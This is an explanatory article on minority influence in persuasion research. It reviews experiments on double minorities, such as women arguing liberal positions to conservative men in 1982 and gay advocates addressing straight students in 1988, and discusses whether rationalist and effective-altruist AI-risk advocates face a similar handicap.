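# Double minorities: persuasion by speakers who differ from their audience in both view and identity

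## What a double minority is and what would count as a double handicap

In the psychology of persuasion, a double minority is a speaker who holds a view few in the audience share and belongs to a group the audience does not count as its own. A single minority differs from the audience only in view. Psychologists compared the two in a 1982 experiment, in which conservative men heard women and men argue for liberal positions, and have disagreed since about whether double minorities are less persuasive. The question has practical importance for rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities whose members warn machine learning researchers and the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

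### How a minority can persuade at all

Until the late 1960s, most psychologists treated social influence as running only from majority to minority (Prislin, 2022, *Minority Influence*). Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, thought this was wrong, because new ideas in science, politics and religion start with a few people who have neither numbers nor authority. He attributed the influence of such minorities to consistency. A few people who keep to one position, agree among themselves and refuse to compromise create a conflict that the majority cannot end by waiting for them to give in. Listeners reject the minority openly, because siding with it would make them deviants too. But some begin to wonder whether the minority is right, reconsider the matter for themselves and change their minds in private. Moscovici called this conversion, and contrasted it with compliance, in which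 people go along with a majority in public but keep their own opinion.

Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, describe the experiment that launched the field in 1969. Groups of six looked at blue slides and named the colour aloud. Two of the six were confederates, who worked for the experimenter but posed as participants, and they called every slide green. The four real participants answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time, against 0.25 percent in groups without confederates. When the confederates said green on only two thirds of the slides, the figure fell to 1.25 percent, no different from the groups without confederates. Working alone, each participant then sorted colours running from blue to green, and those who had sat with confederates who always said green began to say "green" earlier in the series. A follow-up in 1976 added groups in which the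 confederates outnumbered the participants. A consistent majority produced more public agreement than a consistent minority (about 40 percent against 10), but only the consistent minority shifted the later colour judgments.

Later work has supported only part of the theory. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a minority could change even the afterimage people saw once a slide went dark, but other laboratories found the same effect with majorities, which suggests that people had simply looked harder at the slides. The evidence for the broader pattern is stronger. Wood et al. (1994), in *Minority Influence*, pooled 97 experiments and found minorities most influential on measures that were both private and indirectly related to the appeal. The review is also relevant to double minorities because, as Butera and colleagues note, the gap between indirect and direct influence was larger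 when the minority was an actual social group, usually one regarded as deviant, than when it was only a small percentage. Majorities also changed people privately, which Moscovici had not expected. Much of the evidence is old, since research peaked in the 1990s. Prislin counts 238 empirical studies up to the end of 2011 and only 33 more by the end of 2020.

### The terms

People use the word "minority" for small numbers, low power, unpopular opinions, and ethnic or other social groups. Seyranian, Atuel and Crano (2008), in *Dimensions of Majority and Minority Groups*, asked 77 students in Southern California to describe majority and minority groups. The students most often mentioned social categories such as ethnicity and gender. Opinions did not emerge as a category, though the researchers had expected them to. Here, an "opinion minority" means only people whose view on an issue few in the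 audience share, regardless of their numbers in society or how society treats them.

The in-group is the group a listener counts as their own, and an out-group is a group the listener counts as other. The dividing line can be trivial. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, cite experiments in which people favoured their own group after learning only that they supposedly preferred Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's, or the reverse. Who counts as out-group also depends on the audience. A woman addressing an audience of men may be an out-group speaker, although women are not a minority in the population.

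Public influence is change that listeners show in front of others, and private influence is change they report only in confidence. Martin (1988) separated the two in *Ingroup and outgroup minorities*. Sixty-eight British pupils aged fourteen read a text proposing a grant for pupils. Martin attributed the text either to a minority at their own school or to one at a school they looked down on. Some pupils expected others to see their answers, and the rest put them into a ballot box.

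Indirect influence is change on a related issue that the speaker did not argue about. In one study that Butera and colleagues describe, university students encountered a minority's proposal for a final comprehensive exam. Their attitude to the exam measured direct influence, and their attitude to other ways of making the degree harder measured indirect influence. A researcher who recorded only public, direct answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that a minority had failed to persuade.

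The Zeitgeist and self-interest attribution can also affect whether a speaker succeeds, apart from group membership. In this research, the Zeitgeist is the direction in which opinion in the wider society is moving on an issue. Mugny and Pérez cite French experiments from the 1970s in which a feminist minority won people over and an equally consistent anti-feminist minority polarised them. They also warn against using the idea circularly, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that any minority that persuaded people must have had opinion moving its way. Self-interest attribution is a listener's judgment that a speaker argues for a position because they gain from it, as when tenants hear a landlord oppose rent control. Its effect can look like an identity penalty, because out-group speakers often have a stake that in-group speakers lack.

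### Four speakers and two claims

To isolate how much a speaker's identity reduces their influence, a researcher needs to vary two things independently: whether the view is a majority or a minority view among the listeners' peers, and whether the speaker belongs to the in-group or the out-group. This makes four cells, ideally all with the same speech. Suppose the researcher measures listeners' attitudes on a 100-point scale before and after the speech, and records how many points they move towards the speaker's position. The figures below are invented.

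| Speaker | Penalties that add | Penalties that compound |
|---|---|---|
| In-group, majority view | 10 | 10 |
| Out-group, majority view | 7 | 7 |
| In-group, minority view (single minority) | 6 | 6 |
| Out-group, minority view (double minority) | 3 | 0 |

In both columns, an in-group speaker loses 4 points for an unpopular view, and a speaker with a popular view loses 3 points for belonging to the out-group. If the penalties add, the double minority should lose 7 of the original 10 points and score 3. In the compounding column, the double minority scores 0, because out-group identity takes away 6 points when the view is unpopular, compared with 3 when it is popular. Listeners in that column penalize out-group identity more when they also dislike the message.

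The double handicap claim is that a double minority persuades less than a single minority because the speaker's identity adds a penalty to the one for holding an unpopular view. Both columns satisfy this claim. Compounding is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

Many experiments have only the two minority-view cells. Suppose such an experiment yields 6 points for the in-group speaker and 0 for the out-group speaker, with the same message and no other difference between them. The identity penalty is then 6, but these two cells cannot show whether it compounds. The missing cells might be 10 and 7, as in the table, but they might also be 10 and 4, in which case listeners take 6 points off any outsider whatever the outsider argues, and the penalties add exactly. Testing for compounding requires subtracting the identity penalty under a majority view from the identity penalty under a minority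 view. If the cells are equal in size and the answers equally scattered, estimating that difference as precisely as a simple two-cell comparison takes twice as many people per cell, or four times as many in all.

Theories differ on which pattern to expect. According to self-categorization theory, which John Turner and others developed, people expect to agree only with those they see as similar to themselves. They can attribute an outsider's disagreement to the speaker being an outsider, so it doesn't make them doubt or change their own view. Taken strictly, this predicts something like 10, 0, 6 and 0. The double minority does worse than the single minority, but being an outsider reduces influence more for the speaker with the popular view, from 10 to 0 rather than from 6 to 0. Mugny and Pérez argue that listeners who accept a dissenter's view risk taking on the dissenter's bad reputation,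 especially when the dissenter is one of their own. An outsider's argument can therefore be safer to consider, and the last figure could equal or exceed the single minority's 6.

One pair of experiments, reported in David and Turner's (1996) *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, tested all four combinations of in-group or out-group and majority or minority. It used real group memberships and attitudes tied directly to them. Both the out-group majority and the out-group minority moved listeners towards a more extreme version of their own group's position, and the effect did not fade on delayed or private measures. This is good evidence that out-group identity can prevent persuasion even when the speakers are in the majority. It is weaker evidence on whether the two handicaps compound, because the out-group speakers differed in view as well as identity. As Butera and colleagues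 point out, participants already agreed with the in-group's message and disagreed with the out-group's.

### When the handicap can apply

Even if a double handicap were well established, an advocate would face it only if the view was a minority view in that audience and the audience recognised the speaker's group and saw it as different from their own.

A view's minority status can change within a few years. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers focused on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". In the same article, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. But students can be drawn to a field without believing that catastrophe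 is likely, so its popularity alone does not show that most people now accept the warning about existential risk.

Listeners cannot discount a speaker for a group membership they do not notice. Mugny and Pérez describe an experiment in Greece in which a fake test placed participants in "group X". Participants then read a text blaming industry for pollution, supposedly written by a minority from group X or from group Y. Half had to describe the message using personality traits, and half using social facts such as age, profession and politics. The text persuaded more overall when it was attributed to group X, and this advantage was greatest among participants who had to focus on social facts. The general public may not recognize a speaker's membership in effective altruism, since most people do not know the group.

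It takes more than a category label for people to treat a group as other. In Martin (1988), *Minority influence and 'trivial' social categorization*, in-group minorities had more public influence than out-group minorities only when participants also believed that they resembled their own group. The groups' reputations can reverse this result. In a second experiment reported in *The effects of ingroup-outgroup membership on minority influence*, the out-group minority persuaded more when the out-group had a positive image and the in-group a negative one. These were artificial groups in a laboratory, but the reversal fits the explanation in Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, that people resist minorities because they want to align with groups they value and keep their distance from groups they look down on. A speaker from an admired out-group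 may therefore suffer no handicap.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Rationalists are the community around several related blogs and LessWrong, an online forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, drawing on probability theory and psychological research into bias, and they disagree about who belongs. Yudkowsky had already founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Transformer traces modern AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, to his work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a similar history, in which later researchers turned arguments about existential risk from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom into a technical programme. Some alignment researchers still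 publish their findings first on LessWrong. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and some of its members work in machine learning.

Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded its best-known organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, at Oxford in 2012. Much of the early effort went into causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and existential risk from AI is now among the movement's top concerns. The movement matters to AI safety partly because of its funding. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The movement also has close social ties to the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment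 Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that found tight networks and a shared jargon in the AI safety community, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites critics who think these ties have shut out outsiders.

Many people in these circles are themselves machine learning researchers, so it is harder to claim that they address the field as outsiders. Transformer's evidence for this overlap is a set of individual careers, not a count. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and it has also hired from funding and recruiting organisations connected to effective altruism. A machine learning researcher who hears a warning from someone with both kinds of background may see the speaker first as a colleague, who is at most a single minority, or first as an effective altruist, who may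 be a double one.

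## Conservative men hearing women and men argue for liberal positions

Anne Maass, Russell Clark and Gerald Haberkorn published the 1982 experiment as *The Effects of Differential Ascribed Category Membership and Norms on Minority Influence*. Their participants were 120 conservative male undergraduates in the United States. Each group of six included two confederates who argued for a liberal position. Both confederates were men in some groups (a single minority) and women in others (a double minority). A control condition showed how far participants' opinions moved without a liberal minority.

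The researchers also varied the topic. Some groups considered abortion, on which the liberal position agreed with the Zeitgeist, and others considered the death penalty, on which it went against the Zeitgeist. With three conditions (male confederates, female confederates and controls), this made a 2 by 3 design. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each of the six cells held 20 men.

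Maass and her colleagues tested two rival predictions about the women. According to the competence hypothesis, the women would be more persuasive than the men because listeners would see them as better judges of the issue. On abortion, for example, a man may assume that women know more than he does about pregnancy and its consequences. According to the self-interest hypothesis, the women would be less persuasive because listeners would think they stood to gain from what they were arguing for.

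The male confederates had more influence than the female ones, as the self-interest hypothesis predicts. Participants also rated the women as having a stronger self-interest in the issue. Confederates had more influence when they argued in line with the Zeitgeist than against it. The abstract by Maass and her colleagues gives the direction of these results but no means or significance tests, so it supports the existence of a handicap without indicating its size.

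*Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, a summary for students on Simply Psychology, mistakenly credits the 1982 paper with a finding about gay and straight speakers arguing for gay rights. That finding comes from experiments from 1988.

### How a stake weakens an argument

The self-interest hypothesis relies on a principle that the social psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s. When people see an effect that could have several causes, learning that one cause was present makes them less confident in the others. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates this with a wet lawn. The owner of a new sprinkler system sees wet grass in the morning and concludes that the sprinklers worked, but becomes less sure after reading that it rained overnight. Rain does not stop sprinklers from working, but it accounts for the wet grass without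 them.

One possible reason someone argues for a position is that it is right and they have noticed. Another is that they benefit if others accept it. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* gives an everyday example from advertising, in which a celebrity's praise for a product counts for little because the company paid for it. Critics of AI risk advocates make a similar inference when they point to the advocates' funders.

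An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a position is right, and then hears a disinterested person argue for it. The listener believes that such a person would do this 40 percent of the time if the position were right and 10 percent of the time if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the speaker's support counts as evidence, is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The listener's initial odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 4 gives new odds of about 1.71, or a probability of about 63 percent.

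If the speaker has a stake, the listener expects them to argue for the position 90 percent of the time if it is right, but also 60 percent of the time if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so the odds rise to about 0.64 and the probability to 39 percent. The same speech moves this listener 9 percentage points instead of 33. If the listener thought that people with a stake would always argue for the position, right or wrong, the ratio would be 1 and the speech would have no effect.

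On this reasoning, a speaker's stake in an issue can reduce their influence to nothing, but it cannot make listeners more sceptical than they were before. Khemlani and Oppenheimer call it "explaining away" when belief returns to its starting level, and reserve "discounting", in the strict sense, for when it falls below that level. Kelley's original account covers only explaining away. If listeners moved away from a speaker's position, there would have to be another cause, such as a wish to keep their distance from the speaker's group.

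The calculation also shows that the competence and self-interest hypotheses can both be true. Suppose the listener thinks that a woman with a stake also knows more about the subject, and this doubles her likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 3. Her support now raises the listener's estimate to 56 percent instead of 39, still below the 63 percent that a disinterested man achieves. An experimenter who saw the man persuade more might wrongly conclude that listeners gave the woman no credit for competence. We can infer from the 1982 result that whatever counted against the women outweighed any advantage they had in perceived competence.

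A second speaker can widen the gap between disinterested speakers and those with a stake. Butera and colleagues note that agreement among several people is more convincing when listeners believe they reached their views independently, because a personal bias is then less likely to explain it. In the example, two independent and disinterested speakers have a combined ratio of 16, which raises the estimate to 87 percent. Two speakers with a stake have a combined ratio of at most 2.25, which gives 49 percent, if the listener treats their judgments as independent. If the listener thinks the same interest moved both, the second adds less, and perhaps nothing. Maass and her colleagues used pairs of confederates, so two women who agreed on abortion may have gained less from their agreement than two men did.

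None of this proves that the participants reasoned this way. Discounting is common but not universal. In a 1998 review described by Khemlani and Oppenheimer, John McClure found many studies in which people discounted too little or not at all. He also traced some of the apparent evidence for discounting to rating scales with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so participants could not give more weight to one without giving less to the other.

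The self-interest ratings are also weak evidence because participants gave them after encountering the confederates. A man who had already rejected the women's argument might then have rated them as self-interested to justify rejecting it. Khemlani and Oppenheimer give the example of authors who decide that a hostile reviewer must be defending a rival theory, and so avoid asking whether their paper was poor. To show that a perceived stake causes the loss of influence, an experimenter would have to vary it directly, for instance by telling only some participants that a speaker would gain from the policy and telling the others that the same speaker would not.

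### What the two topics can and cannot separate

The choice of topics partly tests whether self-interest is the whole explanation. Women have an obvious stake in abortion law but no comparable stake in the death penalty, since nearly all the people American states execute are men. If self-interest explained everything, the male confederates should have had more influence than the female ones on abortion and no advantage on the death penalty.

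| If the only thing that mattered were... | Abortion | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's perceived self-interest | Men persuade more | No difference |
| The speaker's perceived knowledge of the issue | Women persuade more | No difference |
| Whether the speaker belongs to the listener's group | Men persuade more | Men persuade more |
| The higher status of men | Men persuade more | Men persuade more |

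The table is based on the assumption that listeners infer a speaker's stake from the policy. They might instead suspect any woman who argues for a liberal cause of having an agenda. Perceived self-interest could then produce a gap on the death penalty too. Ratings for each topic would help to settle this, but in their abstract Maass and her colleagues report results only for the experiment as a whole. The abstract doesn't show whether the men's advantage or the women's greater perceived self-interest held on both topics.

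Even separate results would be hard to interpret, because the topic and the Zeitgeist changed together. Suppose, with invented figures, that men listening to women always move half as far as they would for other men. On abortion, with opinion already moving the speakers' way, male confederates might shift them 8 points and female confederates 4. On the death penalty, with opinion moving the other way, the figures might be 2 and 1. Random differences between participants could easily hide that 1-point gap. A researcher would then see a handicap for women only on abortion, where they have a stake, as the self-interest hypothesis predicts, even though self-interest played no part.

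The Zeitgeist result has the same problem, because abortion and the death penalty differ in many ways apart from the direction of public opinion. Conservative students may have held firmer views on one than on the other, or the liberal arguments may have been better on abortion. With only one topic on each side, any of these differences could look like an effect of the Zeitgeist. A stronger design would use at least four topics, two with the Zeitgeist and two against it, and women would have a stake in one topic of each pair.

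It would also need many more participants. With 20 men in a cell, a comparison of male and female confederates across both topics has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment on attitudes. For a single topic, the difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations. To show that the gap was bigger on one topic than on the other, the two gaps would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if participants responded independently. Men in the same group hear the same performance and can influence each other, and 20 men make only five groups of four.

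### Status, and a woman with no stake

A woman addressing men in 1982 was an outsider who also belonged to a lower-status group. Russ (1987), in *Active Minorities and Social Influence*, summarises the psychologist Alice Eagly's argument that men have more influence in groups because people associate them with higher status, and seldom see men and women in equal enough positions to doubt the association. The evidence Russ reviews partly fits this argument. Men tended to have more influence in studies where people interacted in groups, but neither sex had a consistent advantage when participants only read or heard a message.

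Sociologists have separate theories for the two possibilities. *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence* (2024), a University of Maryland dissertation, explains that status characteristics theory predicts people will defer to high-status members of a group, while social identity theory predicts they will defer to members of their own group. Both theories predict that men will favor the male speaker, so researchers can't use an all-male audience to distinguish between them. Women should prefer the female speaker if group membership matters most, and the male speaker if status matters most.

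Russ's experiment, a master's thesis at the College of William and Mary, had listeners of both sexes and used a dispute in which neither sex had an obvious stake. A repairman had broken his leg at a customer's house through the customer's negligence, and 110 students (53 women and 57 men) acted as jurors, deciding how much he should receive for pain and suffering. Russ formed 24 mixed groups, each with four or five students and a male or female confederate. She kept only students who had initially proposed at least $9,000. The confederate argued for $3,000 or $7,000 from a memorised set of arguments, and raised the figure by $1,000 during the discussion to seem less rigid.

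On average, the students' private judgment of the right award fell from $21,636 to $17,177. Neither the confederate's sex nor the student's made a significant difference to the change. Final public and private awards did not differ significantly, and the pattern of results was virtually the same for both, so men were not yielding to a woman in public while privately keeping to their own figure.

The students did, however, rate the male confederates higher on leadership and confidence, and said more often that the men had made them reconsider. They rated the women as less perceptive and less fair. Female students judged the female confederate especially harshly, finding her less admirable than the rest of the group and less likely to make them rethink their position. This is the opposite of what a preference for one's own group would produce, and it suggests that status, or expectations about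 how women should behave, shaped the ratings.

The awards do not establish that female dissenters face no handicap when they have no stake. Russ had no control groups, and she acknowledges that the awards might have fallen anyway through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high answers to be lower the second time. If the confederates caused little of the fall, there was little influence for their sex to affect. Her statistical tests also treated the students as independent, although they had deliberated together, and she could have missed a moderate difference. However, Russ reports that Arbuthnot and Wayner used the same case in 1982 and also found that male and female dissenters were equally influential. In two mock-jury studies from 1976, Nemeth, Endicott and Wachtler found that men and women had the same influence, even though jurors believed that the men had more.

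The jury studies fit the self-interest hypothesis, since the women had nothing to gain and lost no measurable influence. But the studies also differ from the 1982 experiment in other ways. Russ's groups included women as well as men, so a male student had less reason to see the female confederate as an outsider. She disagreed with the others about a sum of money, which did not divide the group along political lines as a liberal argument among conservatives would.

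Some later evidence points towards an advantage for outsiders. *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* reports two studies, one with written scenarios and one with simulated work teams of two in-group members and one out-group member. People responded best when the out-group member was the one who disagreed, whether or not the group difference was relevant to the task. They expected disagreement from an outsider, but not between insiders. These teams had a joint task, where a different view can be useful to everyone. The conservative men in the 1982 research had less to gain from listening, and on abortion they had a ready explanation for why a woman would disagree with them.

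## Straight students hearing gay and straight advocates

Six years after the experiment with conservative men, two of its three authors, Clark and Maass, tested the double handicap with different groups in *Social categorization in minority influence* (1988). They reported three experiments on homosexuality, comparing minorities from inside and outside the listeners' own group, which for a straight audience meant straight and gay speakers. The straight minorities had more influence. The paper's abstract gives no averages, significance tests or numbers of participants, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

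### Talking with a minority and reading about one

Clark and Maass used two procedures. In one, participants interacted with the minority in a small group. In the other, which they call simultaneous social influence, participants read information from a majority and a minority at the same time. The straight minority had the advantage in both.

In a live discussion, confederates who know they are playing gay characters may argue a little differently from those playing straight ones, and participants may interrupt the gay characters more or look at them less. A written message avoids these differences because the experimenter can give everyone the same page and change only the description of the people behind it, but face-to-face discussion is closer to how people meet dissenters in ordinary life. The advantage of straight over gay minorities also appeared in writing, unlike men's advantage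 over women in the studies that Russ reviewed, so it can't be due only to how people treated each other in the room.

Results from the written procedure are hard to interpret because two sources influence the reader at once. Suppose, with invented figures on a 100-point scale, that the majority's message moves readers 6 points toward its view and a straight minority's message moves them 6 points back, for no net change. If a gay minority's message instead leaves them 4 points closer to the majority, the minority's effect may have fallen from 6 points to 2. Or it may still be 6, and the majority's effect may have risen to 10 because the contrast made the majority seem more like the readers' own group. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need another condition in which participants read only the minority's message.

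Experimenters can also have the same actor play a gay speaker to one group and a straight speaker to another, which they can't do when they compare women with men. This removes any difference in voice, looks or skill. But somebody has to tell the listeners the speaker's orientation, and part of any difference in persuasiveness could come from that announcement. A man who mentions that he is gay before defending gay rights may sound candid, while a man who makes a point of being straight may sound as if he is distancing himself from the people he is defending.

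### A finding credited to the wrong paper

Many students will know this research only through Simply Psychology. Its page on minority influence correctly reports that straight advocates of gay rights swayed a straight majority more than gay advocates did, but it credits this finding to the 1982 paper, which was about women and men arguing over abortion and the death penalty. The error appears in both the main text and a list of key points, and the reference list includes the 1982 paper but not the 1988 one. Another version of the page has the same error in its main text.

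Simply Psychology gets the explanation wrong as well as the date, attaching the earlier paper's explanation to the later paper's finding. According to the page, straight listeners identified with the straight minority and saw the gay minority as different from themselves and self-interested. Self-interest did fit the 1982 result, but by 1988 Clark and Maass had concluded that their results supported social identity theory and contradicted the principle behind the self-interest hypothesis.

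### Following one's own group

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at Bristol, developed social identity theory in the 1970s to explain why people favour their own group even when they gain nothing by it. According to Mugny and Pérez, when people sort others into groups, they exaggerate the differences between the groups, especially for individuals near the boundary, and often exaggerate the similarities within each group. They also see themselves as members of one group and take on its characteristics as part of their self-image. Since they want that image to be favourable, they have a motive to rate their own group above others.

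John Turner extended this to persuasion in 1981, predicting that a source from the listener's own group would have more influence than one from outside. Listeners who accept a dissenter's view also risk taking on the dissenter's reputation. A straight student who agrees with a straight advocate of gay rights has sided with an unusual member of his own group, but if he agrees with a gay advocate, he has moved towards a group he may badly want to keep his distance from. Because other people cannot see his sexual orientation, he may also feel he needs to defend his place among straight people.

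This explanation doesn't involve self-interest, and some of the best support for it comes from topics in which nobody had a stake. Mugny and Pérez describe a 1986 experiment in which men and women looked at checked patterns and preferred those in one colour. The experimenters then told them that most people of their own sex, or of the opposite sex, preferred patterns in several colours. Participants moved towards the multicoloured patterns more often when the preference supposedly came from their own sex, but the difference was significant only when the experimenters presented the study as an attempt to find psychological differences between men and women. When they presented it as a study of the patterns themselves, participants paid less attention to which sex the preference came from.

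Robin Martin found a similar advantage among British pupils who read a minority's proposal for a student grant. The minority was of either their own or the opposite sex, and the grant would benefit boys and girls equally. When pupils expected others to learn their answers, the minority of their own sex influenced them more.

The checked patterns also suggest that the 1988 result may depend on the topic. A discussion of gay rights draws attention to the difference between straight and gay people, just as the announcement about psychological differences drew attention to sex. The same gay speaker might lose less influence when arguing about taxes or exams, because listeners have less reason to think about sexual orientation.

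There is also evidence that identification affects influence when researchers vary it by degrees. In a study of attitudes to pollution, Mugny and Stamos Papastamou told participants to name either one or five identities they shared with a minority, such as age, sex or religious background. Those told to name five were more persuaded by the minority's text, particularly by an uncompromising version. But people also identify more with speakers they already agree with. Among participants told to name five, those whose opinions were already close to the minority's named 4.31 on average, against 3.39 for those further away. A researcher who only asks listeners how much they identify with a speaker therefore can't tell whether identification caused the agreement.

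Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny’s Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, credit the research on double minorities, including the experiments on homosexuality, with anticipating the later distinction between in-group and out-group minorities. Much early work had used "minority" and "out-group" interchangeably. If the terms were equivalent, there could be no single minority, a speaker who differs from the audience only in view, and researchers could not ask how much out-group membership adds to the penalty for an unpopular view.

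### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Harold Kelley's discounting principle explains why a speaker's support is less convincing when they have a stake in the issue. Under its counterpart, the augmenting principle, when people see someone act despite a sacrifice or risk that should have deterred them, they give more weight to the causes that favored the action. If a tobacco farmer campaigns for higher cigarette taxes, listeners cannot attribute this to profit, so they are more likely to think the farmer has found good reasons.

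In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, a disinterested speaker raised the listener's estimate that the position was right from 30 percent to 63, and a speaker who stood to gain from it raised the estimate only to 39. Now suppose the speaker stands to lose from the position. The listener expects such a person to argue for it 10 percent of the time if it is right and 1 percent of the time if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the estimate rises from 30 percent to 81, so this speaker is more persuasive than the disinterested one.

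Gay speakers could in principle argue for their own interest, by defending gay rights to an audience that opposes those rights, or against it, by opposing gay rights before an audience that supports them. The two theories agree about only one of these two cases.

| Gay speaker's position | Prediction from Kelley's principle | Prediction from social identity theory |
|---|---|---|
| For gay rights | Less persuasive than a straight speaker | Less persuasive than a straight speaker |
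| Against gay rights | More persuasive than a straight speaker | Less persuasive than a straight speaker |

An experiment in which gay and straight speakers all defend gay rights therefore can't easily distinguish discounting from social identity. Clark and Maass concluded that their results contradicted Kelley, which suggests that they also had gay speakers argue against gay rights and that these speakers didn't gain the predicted advantage. They don't state this in their abstract, and Simply Psychology mentions only speakers in favour. However, their companion paper on abortion from the same year, *The role of social categorization and perceived source credibility in minority influence*, used arguments in both directions, which makes a similar design for homosexuality more likely.

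Alternatively, the augmenting prediction may have failed with speakers in favour of gay rights. An openly gay person who spoke up in the 1980s risked losing friends or a job. A listener who thinks these risks would silence anyone without strong reasons might expect a gay person to speak out 20 percent of the time if the position is right and 5 percent of the time if it is wrong. The ratio is 4, the same as for the disinterested speaker, so the effect of the risk exactly cancels the effect of the stake. On these figures, Kelley's principle predicts no handicap for the gay advocate, and finding one would count against it. However, under this version the principle can predict almost any result, depending on whether listeners think more about what the speaker might gain or might lose.

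Researchers can also test the self-interest explanation by asking listeners how self-interested a speaker seemed and adjusting for the answers, but this tends to leave too much of the gap unexplained. Suppose a straight speaker moves listeners 6 points and a gay speaker moves them 2, entirely because the gay speaker seems self-interested. If half the variation in listeners' ratings of each speaker is random error, the usual adjustment removes only half the gap. The remaining 2 points look like an effect of group membership, though group membership here matters only through perceived self-interest. An experiment with speakers who argue against their own interest avoids this problem because the two explanations then predict opposite results.

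The 1988 results leave open the possibility that a speaker's stake sometimes matters. Mugny and Pérez, citing then-unpublished work by Clark and Maass, conclude that social identification explains more cases than self-interest does, but they still give self-interest an important role. On this view, perceived self-interest can reduce influence in two ways. It makes a speaker's support weaker evidence, and because it is a bad quality, listeners may avoid identifying with a speaker who seems to have it.

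A wish not to resemble the speaker can also drive listeners away from the speaker's position, which discounting alone cannot do. In a 1996 study by Wood and colleagues, students who defined themselves against a minority group changed their opinion on an issue after learning that the group held the same one.

Wood and colleagues also tested how people make such shifts seem reasonable to themselves. Their first experiment used statements with more than one plausible meaning, such as "I would not approve of a friend who took illegal drugs". In a pretest, 69 percent of students took this mildly, as staying friends without condoning the habit. The other 31 percent took it to mean something harsher, such as ending the friendship or reporting the friend. In the main experiment, with 90 students at Texas A&M, those who valued their identity as students there moved towards the supposed majority view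 of their fellow students by interpreting the statement in a way that made it acceptable. "Gay rights" is also ambiguous. A listener might think a straight speaker is asking employers not to sack people for being gay, but that a gay speaker is asking for approval of homosexuality.

### Stigma and mere difference

The United States Supreme Court upheld state laws against gay sex in 1986 and did not reverse itself until 2003. In the 1980s, straight students, perhaps especially young men, risked being thought gay if they agreed with a gay advocate. The experiments therefore combine two things that might reduce a gay speaker's influence: the speaker's difference from the audience and the low regard in which much of the audience held gay people. Mugny and Pérez make the same point about double-minority experiments in general, where the speaker's social category comes with its reputation.

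Reputation seems to account for a good part of the penalty. In the 97 pooled experiments, the gap between direct and indirect influence was larger for socially deviant groups than for minorities defined only by their size. Wood and colleagues give gay students and an international feminist group as examples of the deviant groups. On indirect measures, listeners hardly noticed that their answers might put them on the group's side, so the larger gap suggests that listeners held back on direct measures because of the group's reputation. They held back as much in private as in public, so they seem to have been protecting their self-image as well as their reputation with others.

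A minority's reputation can also change its influence when its group stays the same. Mugny and Pérez describe a version of the blue slide experiment in which participants discussed originality before they saw the slides. The minority that called the slides green then influenced about 13 percent of answers, compared with about 8 percent when the experimenters had presented the task as one about colour perception. The increase is small, probably because an original person can seem either creative or odd. Martin found that an out-group minority could even have more influence than an in-group one when the out-group had the better image.

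To measure difference and stigma separately, an experimenter could add a third speaker, such as a straight student from another university that the listeners neither admire nor look down on. Suppose the straight speaker from their own university shifts their views by 6 points, the one from the other university by 5, and a gay speaker from their own university by 2. Being an outsider would then reduce persuasion by about 1 point, and belonging to a stigmatised group would reduce it by about 3 more. If both outsiders shifted views by 2 points, stigma would add nothing to the effect of difference. The comparison assumes that the two outsiders seem equally different from the listeners, which the experimenter would have to check.

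If most of the penalty for gay speakers came from stigma, Clark and Maass's 1988 experiments would overstate the handicap of a speaker whose group listeners barely know. They might be a better guide to how listeners treat a group they have learned to dislike. Effective altruists could be in either position, depending on the audience. The handicap for gay speakers may also have shrunk as attitudes to homosexuality have improved, and the 1988 experiments cannot show how much remains. Field experiments with gay and transgender canvassers provide more recent evidence, from voters instead of students.

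The results are harder to generalise because the participants were students, who could be either more or less receptive to gay advocates than other people. Students have often been more tolerant of homosexuality than older adults, so any handicap gay advocates face among students would probably be larger among older adults. But many students are still working out who they are and care a great deal about the opinions of the people they live among, which could make them unusually reluctant to be associated with a stigmatised group.

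### Whether listeners thought opinion was moving

In the 1982 experiment, minorities had more influence when they argued in line with the Zeitgeist. In 1988, Clark and Maass found no relation between how much the minority influenced students and whether those students thought society was becoming more favourable to the minority's view.

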